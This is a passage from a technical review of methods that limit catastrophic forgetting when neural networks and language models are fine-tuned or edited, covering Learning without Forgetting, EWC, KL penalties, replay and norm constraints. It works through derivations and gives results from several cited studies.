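4. Train all the weights on the new images, with a loss that rewards correct new labels and penalises departures from the recorded probabilities.

Apart from ordinary weight decay, the loss in the last step is

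$$L=L_{\text{new}}+\lambda_o L_{\text{old}},\qquad L_{\text{old}}=-\sum_i y_i'\,\ln \hat y_i' ,$$

where $y_i'$ comes from the recorded probability of old class $i$ and $\hat y_i'$ from the current one. $L_{\text{old}}$ equals $D_{\text{KL}}(y'\,\|\,\hat y')$ plus a constant that depends only on the recorded probabilities, so minimising one minimises the other. The primes mark an adjustment that gives small probabilities more weight: the method takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20.

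In one experiment, a network that recognised 365 kinds of scene learned to tell bird species apart. Learning without Forgetting used each bird photograph to train the new output layer to identify the species and the old one to reproduce the scene probabilities it had given before training, even if no scene label fitted the picture. Accuracy on scenes fell by 8.4 percentage points with plain fine-tuning, 3.8 with Learning without Forgetting, and 1.5 with joint training, which also used the old images.

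The method works less well when the new images contain little information about the old task. Li and Hoiem expected this when they taught a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of objects, to recognise handwritten digits. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 10.1 points with fine-tuning, 7.3 with Learning without Forgetting and 0.1 with joint training. The penalty prevented only about a quarter of the drop in accuracy, compared with more than half in the bird experiment.

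They also tried a plain L2 penalty on the shared weights at several strengths, but it gave a worse trade-off between the tasks. They suggest that many small weight changes can add up to a large change in the outputs. How they measured the change in outputs mattered much less. Penalising absolute or squared differences between the probabilities did nearly as well as their own loss, so the benefit seems to come from restraining the outputs rather than from any special property of KL.

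Part of the forgetting came from the new output layer's random weights. When Li and Hoiem skipped the third step while training the ImageNet network to recognise birds, ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning was 42.5% instead of 50.9%. With their own method, skipping the step lowered accuracy only from 54.7% to 53.5%. The penalty's apparent benefit therefore depends on how carefully the experimenter trains the unpenalised baseline.

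When a model learns a series of tasks, the method records the model's outputs for all the old tasks again before each new one, so the penalty also preserves any damage already done. *In Defense of the Learning Without Forgetting for Task Incremental* (2021) reports that the method can beat newer ones given a suitable network architecture and standard image augmentation, although the prevailing view is that it fails on long sequences.

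### New inputs, old inputs and generated inputs

Using the new task's inputs is the easiest choice, since they are already available. The digit experiment shows the main weakness of this choice, and *Encoder Based Lifelong* (2017) also shows it in a bound on the old task's error. One term in the bound comes from using new inputs in place of old ones, and training on the new task does not change that term.

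A model with a single set of outputs has a further problem. In Learning without Forgetting, the species label and the scene probabilities belong to different output layers, so a network can satisfy both. A language model has only one distribution over answers to "Who is the prime minister of the UK?". Suppose that the reference model gives May a probability of 0.90 and Johnson 0.05. Training towards Johnson with a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the same question minimises $-\ln q(\text{Johnson})+\lambda D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$, and the best possible probabilities are

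$$q(\text{Johnson})=\frac{1+0.05\lambda}{1+\lambda},\qquad q(\text{May})=\frac{0.90\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

At $\lambda=1$, Johnson beats May by 0.525 to 0.45, but at $\lambda=2$, May wins by 0.60 to 0.37 however long the training runs. The edit can succeed only if $\lambda$ is below about 1.18. A penalty computed only on other questions has no such built-in limit, and it interferes with the edit only because the answers share weights.

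New inputs can still be useful for measurement. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that the divergence on new-task inputs predicts forgetting. They also note that a general-purpose model has too many old tasks for anyone to measure the divergence on all of them.

Storing old inputs addresses the mismatch directly. In *Few-Shot Self Reminder to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting*, Wen, Cao and Huang (2018) kept a few old images and the old network's scores for each class, before conversion into probabilities, then penalised the squared change in those scores during later training. They preferred this to KL because KL gives little weight to differences among improbable answers, which can still contain information about what the network has learned. One stored image per class was enough to make forgetting gradual. On five versions of the digit task with shuffled pixels, the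 method matched EWC's accuracy with as little as 5% of the memory, because EWC stores an old value and an importance for every weight.

Replay can pair stored inputs with the model's own answers instead of the original ones. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) kept old prompts, had the latest model answer them, and mixed the best-scoring answers into the next task's training data. Like a KL penalty, training on the model's own answers pulls it towards its earlier behaviour, though the method has no explicit KL term. On a sequence of eight tasks, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B had a backward transfer of −13.9 points with no protection, −4.3 with replay of the original answers and −2.3 with replay of its own best-scoring answers. Replaying its low-scoring answers did worse than replaying the originals.

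Language models can also generate the inputs. Bansal and Sanghavi (2025), in *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting*, gave a model only the marker that opens a text and let it write whatever came next. If $x$ is a text drawn from the reference model in this way, then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,p_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{ref}}}\left[\ln p_{\text{ref}}(x)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{ref}}}\left[\ln p_\theta(x)\right].$$

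The first term of the KL penalty doesn't depend on the new weights, and the second is the ordinary loss for predicting text generated by the reference model. Training on that text therefore estimates the penalty without running the reference model again. This was tested by fine-tuning OLMo-1B, a small language model with public pretraining data, on mathematics problems.

| Protection | Average score on old tasks | Score on new mathematics task |
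|---|---|---|
| Model before fine-tuning | 29.5 | 1.6 |
| None | 23.6 | 29.5 |
| Model's own answers to the new task's questions | 25.1 | 19.7 |
| Stored pretraining text | 24.7 | 15.1 |
| Generated text, as much as the new data | 27.4 | 26.0 |
| Generated text, half as much as the new data | 28.2 | 29.3 |
| Plain L2 penalty | 27.3 | 28.4 |

Training on the model's own answers to the new questions did badly, as the prime minister example suggests, because it gave the model two conflicting answers to each question. Mixing generated text with the new data beat a tuned L2 penalty by only about one point on each measure, and only with the right amount of generated text. When the amounts of generated and new data were equal, L2 did about as well on the old tasks and better on the new one.

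Generated text surprisingly beat the real pretraining text, probably because Bansal and Sanghavi trained on the stored text with the ordinary prediction loss, which teaches the model to imitate the text rather than to keep its earlier predictions. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of the text and the loss. They taught a version of Meta's Llama with one billion weights to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. A KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting, whether they computed it on text that Llama had generated or on another model's pretraining data. Training on that pretraining data with the ordinary prediction loss caused more forgetting than using no protection at all. So a KL penalty apparently doesn't require the original inputs, as long as the new ones cover similar material.

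No choice of inputs for the penalty helps if the network doesn't have room for both the old knowledge and the new. Marek and colleagues pretrained two small models of the same size, mainly on English, and then fine-tuned them on Spanish with a KL penalty. The model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The model pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other.

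### For small changes, EWC approximates a KL penalty

Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, show how the KL penalty relates to the Fisher information. Let $\theta$ be the reference weights and $\delta$ a small change to them. Expanding the new log-probabilities to second order gives

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\theta+\delta})\approx-\,\delta\cdot\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla\ln p_\theta\right]-\tfrac12\,\delta^\top\,\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla^2\ln p_\theta\right]\delta ,$$

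where the averages run over the chosen inputs and over answers drawn from the reference model. The first average is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1, so raising some of them must lower others by the same total. For the same reason, the average in the second term is minus the Fisher information matrix $F$, which leaves

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\theta+\delta})\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\,\delta .$$

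Keeping only the diagonal of $F$, computed on the old data, gives EWC's penalty. EWC therefore approximates a KL penalty measured on old inputs. Learning without Forgetting measures its penalty on new inputs, so the two methods can protect different behaviour even when the weights barely change.

The derivation holds even if the old training didn't reach a minimum of its loss. The divergence is zero at the reference weights and can't be negative, so it always has a minimum there, even if the reference model is wrong about many old inputs. A KL penalty therefore preserves wrong answers along with right ones, and De Cao and colleagues' retain accuracy is higher when both are preserved.

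The approximation is the same for both directions of KL. In the worked case, if we treat the log-probabilities of the three answers as adjustable scores, they change by −0.154, 0.405 and 0. The formula then gives 0.024 nats, close to the exact values of 0.027 and 0.029 for the two directions.

For larger changes, the two penalties can differ sharply. In a simple example, a model chooses between two answers, and its only weight is the difference between their scores. The reference model gives its preferred answer a probability of 99%.

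| New probability of that answer | $D_{\text{KL}}(\text{reference}\,\|\,\text{new})$ | Fisher approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.0031 | 0.0024 |
| 90% | 0.071 | 0.028 |
| 50% | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| 1% | 4.50 | 0.42 |

When the two answers are equally likely, the true divergence is six times the approximation. Wen and colleagues attribute the problem to EWC's Fisher matrix, which is fixed at the old weights. If the model is confident at those weights, the matrix has the small values that Liu and Chang set out to correct. Training recomputes a KL penalty at every step, so the penalty responds as soon as an answer's probability starts to fall.

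EWC has an advantage when the old data are available only for a limited time. It uses them once, to compute the Fisher information, and then needs only the stored values. A KL penalty needs inputs throughout training. If those inputs are a poor substitute for the old data, the penalty may preserve the model's answers to the wrong inputs, even though its formula is more accurate than EWC's.

### How far a score can fall

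A small divergence also limits how much the model's performance can change. Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, state the limit for any score $f_x(y)$ between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For inputs $x$ drawn from a fixed test distribution,

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{new}}\,f_x(y)-\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{ref}}\,f_x(y)\Big|\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_x\sqrt{2\,D_{\text{KL}}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{reference})} .$$

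The proof uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two models assign to the same set of answers. The change in expected score is at most twice this distance, and by Pinsker's inequality, the distance is at most $\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}/2}$. Combining these gives the bound $\sqrt{2D_{\text{KL}}}$.

In the worked case, the divergence in this direction is 0.029 nats, so the expected score can change by at most $\sqrt{0.058}\approx0.24$. The largest possible change is 0.1, which happens if the first answer is the correct one and its probability falls from 0.7 to 0.6. The bound can be halved to 0.12, because for scores between 0 and 1 the change can't exceed the total variation distance.

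The square root makes the guarantee weak for the small losses that matter in editing. The bound of Khan and colleagues rules out a fall of more than one percentage point only if the divergence is at most 0.00005 nats on every input, almost 600 times less than in the worked case. Chen and colleagues give a bound without the square root, in which a small update raises the loss on an old task by at most a constant times the average divergence on that task's prompts. They don't give the constant's value, so the bound can't be calculated for a particular model.

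The theorem also assumes that the model samples its answers according to their probabilities. Tests of editing usually check only the model's top-ranked answer, which can flip after a tiny change in the probabilities. If two answers go from 51% and 49% to 49% and 51%, the divergence is only 0.0008 nats and the expected score changes by at most 0.02, but a test of the top answer would record a different response.

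Most importantly, the bound holds only for the inputs on which the divergence is measured. A low divergence on Wikipedia sentences does not guarantee a low divergence on questions about heads of government. Even when the relevant inputs are measured, a low average can hide severe damage to a few answers. If an answer's probability falls from 99% to 1% on one question in 10,000 and nothing else changes, the average divergence is only 0.00045 nats. An edit to the model's answer about the president of the United States could therefore also change its answer about the British prime minister while hardly adding to the penalty.

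## How well do these penalties work when tasks are learned in sequence?

Both kinds of penalty greatly reduce forgetting when the tasks are similar and the network receives a task label with each test input. They do much worse when the tasks differ widely. Without old examples, the penalties can fail almost completely when the network must distinguish between classes it learned at different times. In language models, a KL penalty can nearly eliminate forgetting, but it can also stop the model from learning the new task.

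### Shuffled digits and Atari games

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on the shuffled-digit tasks. They trained a network with two hidden layers on three tasks in turn, with 20 passes through the data for each. With plain training, the network learned each new task, but its accuracy on the earlier ones kept falling. A plain L2 penalty protected the first task much better, but only by keeping the network from learning the second properly. With EWC, the network learned the new tasks and stayed accurate on the old ones.

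However, plain L2 worked well in Bansal and Sanghavi's experiment with OLMo-1B. A pretrained language model probably has to change less to learn mathematics problems than a small network does to read digits whose pixels have been rearranged.

In the harder Atari experiment, Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a program on ten games in random order, returning to each game several times. They scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better, so the maximum total was 10. Under plain training the total stayed below 1. With EWC the program learned several games, though its total was lower than that of ten separate networks, one per game. Besides the penalty, the program also relied on a few weights specific to each game, replay of recent experience within a game, and a separate component that recognised which game it was playing.

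One experiment tested why EWC fell short by adding random noise to the weights of a network trained on one game. Noise concentrated on weights with low Fisher information did less harm than evenly spread noise, so the Fisher information helps identify the important weights. But noise restricted to changes that should have had no effect, according to the Fisher information, did as much harm as the concentrated noise. EWC therefore leaves some weights free to move even though the game depends on them.

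Kirkpatrick and colleagues also used the Fisher information to see which weights the digit tasks shared. When two tasks shuffled nearly the whole image in different ways, the network used largely different weights near the input but many of the same weights near the output. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) found in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* that most forgetting happens in the layers near the output. They trained image classifiers on two tasks in turn, then reset some layers to their values from before the second task. Resetting the later layers recovered much more of the lost accuracy on the first task than resetting the earlier ones. EWC and replay both worked mainly by keeping these later layers stable.

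They also explain why forgetting is worst for tasks of intermediate similarity. Suppose that training on the second task changes only the last layer, which combines fixed features $g_\mu$ of the input. One step of size $\eta$ then changes the output $f$ on an old input $x$ by

$$\Delta f(x)=-\eta\sum_{x'}\Theta(x,x')\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x')},\qquad \Theta(x,x')=\sum_\mu g_\mu(x)\,g_\mu(x'),$$

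where $x'$ runs over the new training inputs and $L$ is the new loss. If the old and new inputs have no features in common, $\Theta$ is zero and the old output doesn't change. If the two tasks are identical, the output changes in a direction that suits both. The damage comes from inputs that share features but need different outputs, such as questions about two heads of government.

### When the network knows which task it faces

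*A continual learning survey* (De Lange et al., 2019) compared the main methods on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The network learned ten tasks of 20 classes each. It had a separate output layer for each task and was told at test time which one to use, so random guessing would score 5%. Forgetting is the average drop in a task's accuracy, in percentage points, from when the network first learned the task to the end of the sequence.

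| Method | Final accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 21.3% | 26.9 |
| EWC | 42.4% | 7.5 |
| Memory Aware Synapses | 46.9% | 1.6 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 41.9% | 3.1 |
| Basic replay, 4,500 stored images | 37.3% | 9.2 |
| iCaRL, 4,500 stored images | 47.3% | −1.1 |
| PackNet | 49.1% | 0.0 |
| Joint training on all tasks | 55.7% | – |

Memory Aware Synapses is a weighted L2 penalty like EWC, but it measures a weight's importance by how much changing it affects the size of the outputs. iCaRL combines replay with an output penalty. PackNet reserves some weights for each task and then freezes them, which prevents forgetting.

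EWC and Learning without Forgetting both roughly doubled the accuracy of plain fine-tuning, and both beat basic replay when it could store 4,500 images. De Lange and colleagues chose that limit because 4,500 images take up about as much memory as a copy of the network. With 9,000 images, basic replay also reached 42.4%.

The two penalties ended with similar accuracy, but with the output penalty (Learning without Forgetting) the network learned less and forgot less than with EWC. Adding the two columns gives a rough estimate of the accuracy on each task just after the network learned it, which is about 50% for EWC and 45% for Learning without Forgetting.

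This trade-off depends on how De Lange and colleagues set the strength of each penalty. They started with a strong penalty and halved it until accuracy on the new task was at least 80% of what plain fine-tuning achieved. A method could therefore lose up to a fifth of fine-tuning's accuracy on the new task to protect the old ones. A single edit doesn't allow a partial loss like this, because the model either gives the new answer or doesn't.

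EWC's results also varied with the network and the order of the tasks. Its accuracy was 45.1% in a network with 0.6 million weights but 31.1% in a wider one with 9 million. Learning without Forgetting did best in the wider network. When the tasks went from easy to hard instead of in random order, EWC's accuracy in the standard network fell from 42.4% to 34.1%. A difference of a few points between two methods in the table is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

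Both penalties worked less well when the tasks had less in common. De Lange and colleagues trained a larger network on eight very different tasks, from recognising flowers to reading house numbers. The best final accuracy was 42.0% with EWC and 30.6% with Learning without Forgetting, compared with 64.9% with PackNet. On a sequence of ten groups of plants, animals and fungi, average forgetting with Learning without Forgetting was 13.8 points, over four times that on Tiny ImageNet. Li and Hoiem had seen the same weakness when their new task was reading digits.

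When the network learned the smallest task in that sequence, which had only five classes of fungi and 645 training images, its accuracy on all four earlier tasks dipped. This happened with EWC and with two similar weight penalties. De Lange and colleagues suspect that the network overfitted to so few images and classes. EWC seemed the most prone to such dips, which is a concern for editing, where the new data are a single example.

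### When the network doesn't know the task

A language model has one set of outputs for every question, and nobody tells it which dataset a question comes from. van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, tested how much this matters by running the same sequences in three ways. In one sequence, a network learned the ten digits as five pairs, say 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. The three tests differ in what the network must do afterwards:

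- In task-incremental learning, the network knows which pair a digit belongs to and chooses between the two.
- In domain-incremental learning, it doesn't know the pair and only has to say whether the digit is the first or second member of its pair.
- In class-incremental learning, it must pick the right digit out of all ten.

The other sequence used CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, divided into ten tasks of ten classes. Replay stored 100 examples per class. The table gives the final accuracy in percent.

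| Method | Digits: task | Digits: domain | Digits: class | Photos: task | Photos: domain | Photos: class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 | 61.4 | 18.4 | 7.7 |
| EWC | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 | 76.3 | 21.7 | 8.2 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 99.6 | 71.2 | 21.9 | 78.6 | 29.5 | 25.6 |
| Replay | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 | 76.4 | 39.0 | 37.6 |
| Joint training | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 | 78.8 | 46.9 | 49.8 |

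When the network was given the task's identity, both penalties came close to joint training. This is less impressive than it looks, because splitting the available weights into a separate small network for each task prevents any forgetting and scored 76.8% on the photographs, slightly more than EWC.

In the class-incremental test, EWC was hardly better than no protection. A network that labeled every image as one of the last two digits it had learned would score about 20%, almost exactly what EWC scored. Van de Ven and colleagues suggest that EWC does poorly because the network never compares classes from different tasks during training. It learns to tell 0 from 1 and later to tell 2 from 3. A penalty can preserve the first skill while the network learns the second, but neither skill is enough to distinguish 1 from 2. Replay provides that comparison by training the network on old and new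 digits together.

The penalties also did poorly in the domain-incremental test, where the network never has to tell the pairs apart, so a lack of comparisons can't fully explain their poor results. In both sequences, EWC scored only about three points higher than no protection. This test is the closest of the three to editing, because the form of the answer stays the same while the inputs change.

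An output penalty did much better when it was measured on old inputs. Van de Ven and colleagues also tested FROMP, which penalises changes to the network's outputs on stored examples. With 100 stored digits per class, it scored 84.9% in the domain-incremental test and 77.4% in the class-incremental one. Learning without Forgetting, which measures its penalty on new inputs, scored 71.2% and 21.9%. The two methods differ in other ways, but a gap this large suggests that the choice of inputs matters a lot. FROMP still did worse than replaying the same number of examples, and it took too much computation to run on the photographs.

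### KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that predicts how much a model forgets, regardless of how it is trained. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on answers from an outside source, with reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with three billion weights, on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and measured forgetting with six general benchmarks covering abilities such as common sense and programming. They also trained OpenVLA, a robot-control model with seven billion weights, to pick up a can in a simulator, and tested whether it could still open and close drawers.

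Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, even without a KL penalty, improved performance on the new tasks with little loss of old abilities. Supervised fine-tuning caused much more forgetting when it reached similar performance on the new tasks. Versions of Qwen with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights all had the same trade-off under supervised fine-tuning.

To study the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues used a small network and a task with many equally good solutions. The network saw an image of a digit and had to name any digit of the same parity, so for a 4, the correct answers were 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. They first trained the network on this task and on recognising clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Using hundreds of runs, they fitted a quadratic curve to predict forgetting from each of several quantities, and measured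 the fit by $R^2$, where 1 is perfect.

| Quantity | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| $D_{\text{KL}}(\text{reference}\,\|\,\text{new})$ on the new task | 0.96 |
| $D_{\text{KL}}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{reference})$ on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance on the new task | 0.80 |
| Squared weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

The Fisher-weighted change is essentially what EWC penalises. It predicted forgetting much less well than KL did, even though Shenfeld and colleagues computed the Fisher information on the old task and the KL only on the new one. KL predicted forgetting less well in the language models, with an $R^2$ of 0.71.

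They then tested the idea by choosing the training labels directly. For each image, they calculated which probabilities were closest in KL to the original network's while allowing only correct answers. This keeps the relative probabilities of the correct digits and sets the others to zero. Supervised training on labels drawn from these "oracle" probabilities caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on answers from a network already trained with reinforcement learning caused about as much forgetting as the reinforcement learning itself. The choice of training answers therefore seems to matter more than the algorithm.

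The oracle works because the task has many correct answers, and an edit usually has only one. If the reference model gives the correct answers a total probability of $p$, the smallest possible divergence for a model that always answers correctly is

$$\min D_{\text{KL}}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{reference})=-\ln p .$$

In the earlier example, the reference model gives Johnson a probability of 0.05, so any model that always answers Johnson has a divergence of $-\ln 0.05\approx3.0$ nats on that question. The divergence on the edited question is therefore the same whether or not the edit damaged the model's other answers.

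In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found a weaker relationship between KL and forgetting. They trained four Llama and Qwen models, with one to eight billion weights, on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic game. Like Shenfeld and colleagues, they found that reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. On the arithmetic game, supervised fine-tuning raised the eight-billion-weight Llama's score by 25.5 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 36.4 points. Reinforcement learning raised its game score by 60.4 points and slightly raised its average on the other tasks.

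But the correlation between KL on the new task and forgetting was only 0.52 across the reported models, tasks and methods. In some comparisons, the model with the higher KL forgot less. After a small Llama model learned the general knowledge questions from its own earlier answers, it had a KL of 39.3 and lost 34.6 points on other tasks. When it learned them from a larger model's answers, it had a KL of 48.4 but lost only 28.9 points. Part of the low correlation may come from pooling tasks with very different scales, since the arithmetic game produced KL values in the hundreds. The reversals within a single task are harder to explain, though each KL estimate used only 100 examples.

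### What happens when training includes a KL penalty

None of this shows that adding a KL penalty would prevent forgetting. In the experiments of Shenfeld and colleagues, the divergence was a by-product of the training method and the choice of answers. A penalty forces the divergence down, which can happen because the model learns less of the new task.

Chen, Razin and colleagues tested the explicit KL penalty by running reinforcement learning with and without it. The trade-off between new learning and forgetting was similar in every comparison except when Llama models learned to follow instructions, so the penalty explains little of reinforcement learning's advantage. Models trained without the penalty usually forgot so little that it had almost no forgetting to prevent, so these results don't show that KL penalties are useless.

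They attribute the advantage to training on answers from the current model. Supervised fine-tuning caused much less forgetting when the model wrote new training answers at the start of each pass through the data. Answers written once, before training began, were not enough.

They also offer a simulation as an explanation, in which a model's behaviour is a mixture of two bell curves, one for the old behaviour and one for the new. Training on samples of the new behaviour reduced the overlap with the old curve by 0.12, whereas training on the model's own samples left the old curve largely intact. However, *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out that the target included only the new behaviour in the first kind of training, but also included the old behaviour in the second. The simulation can't separate the effect of the different targets from that of the training method.

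Supervised fine-tuning causes more forgetting, so a penalty has more to prevent. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested KL penalties on language models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. It used LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. A penalty with a strength of 0.01 almost eliminated forgetting, but the models learned somewhat less of the new material. At 0.001, they learned slightly more and forgot substantially less than with ordinary fine-tuning. Combining the weaker penalty with replay of text similar to the original training data reduced forgetting more than sevenfold on average, with no loss of new learning.

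The effect of a KL penalty depends on the inputs used to measure it as well as on its strength. Marek and colleagues gave their KL penalty ten times the weight of the new loss and measured it on earlier training data or on text that the model had generated. The penalty led to the least forgetting of the methods they compared, but ordinary training on the same texts did only slightly worse. When suitable old inputs are available, much of the benefit may therefore come from the inputs rather than from the KL formula.

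The on-policy replay experiments of Chen, Zhu and colleagues provide the clearest case of a KL penalty that protects old tasks by blocking new ones. They compared on-policy replay with self-distillation fine-tuning, which adds a KL penalty to keep the model close to a "teacher" copy of itself. Qwen2.5-7B learned eight tasks in turn, including summarising transcripts of council meetings. On-policy replay could store at most 1% as many examples as the new task had.

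| Protection | Average score | Backward transfer | Score on meeting summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | −13.9 | 59.2 |
| Replay of the original answers | 62.6 | −4.3 | 59.7 |
| Replay of the model's own best answers | 65.5 | −2.3 | 63.8 |
| KL penalty | 61.2 | −1.0 | 27.8 |

The model forgot least with the KL penalty, but its score on meeting summaries was less than half its score without protection. The penalty also lowered that score from 59.6 to 37.2 with Qwen3-8B and from 60.6 to 30.5 with Llama 3.1-8B. Backward transfer doesn't capture this failure to learn because it measures only what a model loses after learning a task.

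Chen, Zhu and colleagues argue that the penalty kept the model too close to its old behaviour on tasks that required a large change. The training loss stopped falling early on summarising meetings, completing code and simplifying German news. But the final score on German news was as good as with replay, so the early plateau can't fully explain the poor summaries. They also suggest that the summaries were poor because the teacher copy made things up and the model learned to do the same.

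The comparison may also be unfair to the penalty. Chen, Zhu and colleagues used the same training settings for every method and don't report results for different penalty strengths. A weaker penalty might have let the model learn to summarise meetings, as one did in the LoRA experiments. Ordinary replay did much better when it could store 10% of the data instead of 1%. Its average score rose to 66.1 and its backward transfer to −1.4, close to the KL penalty's −1.0, and it didn't fail on meeting summaries.

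## Do the penalties protect other answers when a single example is edited?

In most experiments the penalties protect other answers, but they often make the edit itself less effective. Limits on how far the weights can move and KL penalties on the outputs both preserved more of a model's other answers than plain fine-tuning did. However, more of the edits failed, or changed the answer to the edited question but not to its rephrasings. Most of the evidence comes from three studies published in 2020 and 2021, and all the models date from before 2023. None of the three tested a plain L2 penalty when fine-tuning on single edits, although Huang and colleagues cite two of them for the claim that such penalties hardly work in editing.

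### Changing a batch of facts in BERT

In *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020) changed facts in BERT, a Google language model that fills in missing words. The facts came from T-REx, a dataset that pairs each fact with sentences from Wikipedia. One of these sentences describes Natalie Lowe as a dancer from Sydney. To change a fact, they replaced the answer in all of its sentences, for example Sydney with London, and trained BERT on the altered sentences. They tested BERT on a new wording, "Natalie Lowe was born in", so accuracy on the changed facts measures generality as well as reliability.

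In these experiments, Zhu and colleagues changed at least 32 facts at once, rather than one, and trained BERT on many sentences about each. With 512 facts, one pass through the data took 112 batches of 128 sentences, or about 28 sentences per fact.

They first trained BERT on the original facts, which raised its accuracy on them from 28.9% to 50.5%. Then they trained one of its 12 blocks (the layers that process the text in turn) on 32 changed facts.

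| Block trained | Limit on weight changes | Accuracy on changed facts | Accuracy on other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 77.5% | 0.4% |
| Sixth | None | 77.5% | 15.1% |
| Last | None | 82.5% | 1.1% |
| Last | Best limit tried | 77.8% | 43.4% |

Without a limit, BERT lost most of the other facts, and almost all of them when training changed the first or last block. The limit prevented most of this loss. It also lowered accuracy on the changed facts by 4.7 points, but that is only one or two of the 32 facts.

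The limit is a norm constraint, which sets a maximum distance $\delta$ between the new weights $\theta$ and the original weights $\theta_0$:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1m\sum_{x}L(x;\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert\le\delta ,$$

where the sum runs over the $m$ training sentences about the changed facts. After each training step, the program moves the weights back to the nearest permitted point. An L2 penalty only makes large changes costly, so a large enough reduction in the new loss can outweigh it. Nothing can outweigh a norm constraint, and if no weights within the limit give the new answer, the edit fails.

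Zhu and colleagues measured the distance in two ways. The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, and limiting it means shrinking all the changes by the same factor. The L∞ norm is the largest change in any single weight, and limiting it means cutting off each weight's change at $\pm\delta$. The L∞ limit gave consistently more stable results, and all their reported figures for constrained training use it.

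L∞ and L2 limits allow different changes. In a block with seven million weights, an L∞ limit of 0.001 lets every weight move by 0.001, for a total L2 distance of about 2.6. An L2 limit of 2.6 would also let a single weight move by 2.6 if no others changed. So good results with an L∞ limit don't establish that an L2 limit would work as well.

Another experiment shows how the choice of $\delta$ affects the results. It changed 32 facts in the first block of a BERT model without the extra training on T-REx.

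| Limit $\delta$ | Accuracy on changed facts | Accuracy on other facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 15.6% | 27.8% |
| 0.002 | 58.1% | 23.5% |
| 0.004 | 71.3% | 17.7% |
| None | 75.0% | 0.3% |

The model's original accuracy was 28.9%, so the tightest limit preserved nearly all of it but blocked most of the changes. The loosest limit allowed almost as many changes as unlimited training and still kept more than half of the original accuracy. Zhu and colleagues chose $\delta$ to maximise the average of the two accuracies, so their main results show the best balance they found.

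The limit protected less as the number of changed facts grew. When the last block was trained, accuracy on the other facts was 43.4% with 32 changed facts and 14.7% with 512. The first block did best of the three the researchers compared, with 21.1% on the other facts and 72.9% on the changed ones. On zsRE, they changed up to 2,048 facts, and accuracy again fell more on the other facts than on the changed ones as the number rose. They suspect that a single block has too little capacity for so many changes.

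Adding replay to the norm constraint hardly helped. When sentences about unchanged facts made up half of each training batch, accuracy on the other facts rose from 43.4% to 46.5% with 32 changes, but fell from 21.1% to 18.5% with 512 changes in the first block. One reason may be that training went through the changed facts ten times but reached only about a tenth of the unchanged ones.

Zhu and colleagues also tried a limit based on the Fisher information, as in EWC, and found that it did no better than the L∞ limit. They approximated the Fisher information on batches of 128 examples, possibly in a way that lets opposite gradients cancel out, so the result is weak evidence against weighting the limit by importance.

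### Norm constraints on single edits

De Cao and colleagues applied the L∞ limit to isolated edits. They edited a 110-million-weight BERT model that judged FEVER claims and a 139-million-weight BART model that answered zsRE questions. In their basic method, they fine-tuned the model on the edit until its answer changed, for at most 100 steps. For the constrained version, they tried five limits and chose the one with the highest sum of edit success and retain accuracy (the share of other answers that stay the same).

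The table also includes the paper's own method, a separate network that learns to make edits. Edit success is measured only on the edited input, and the rephrasings are machine-generated. All figures are percentages.

| Method | zsRE: edit success | zsRE: retain accuracy | zsRE: rephrasings | FEVER: edit success | FEVER: retain accuracy | FEVER: rephrasings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 100.0 | 67.6 | 97.8 | 100.0 | 87.0 | 95.6 |
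| Same, with L∞ limit | 80.7 | 95.6 | 76.4 | 100.0 | 94.1 | 83.3 |
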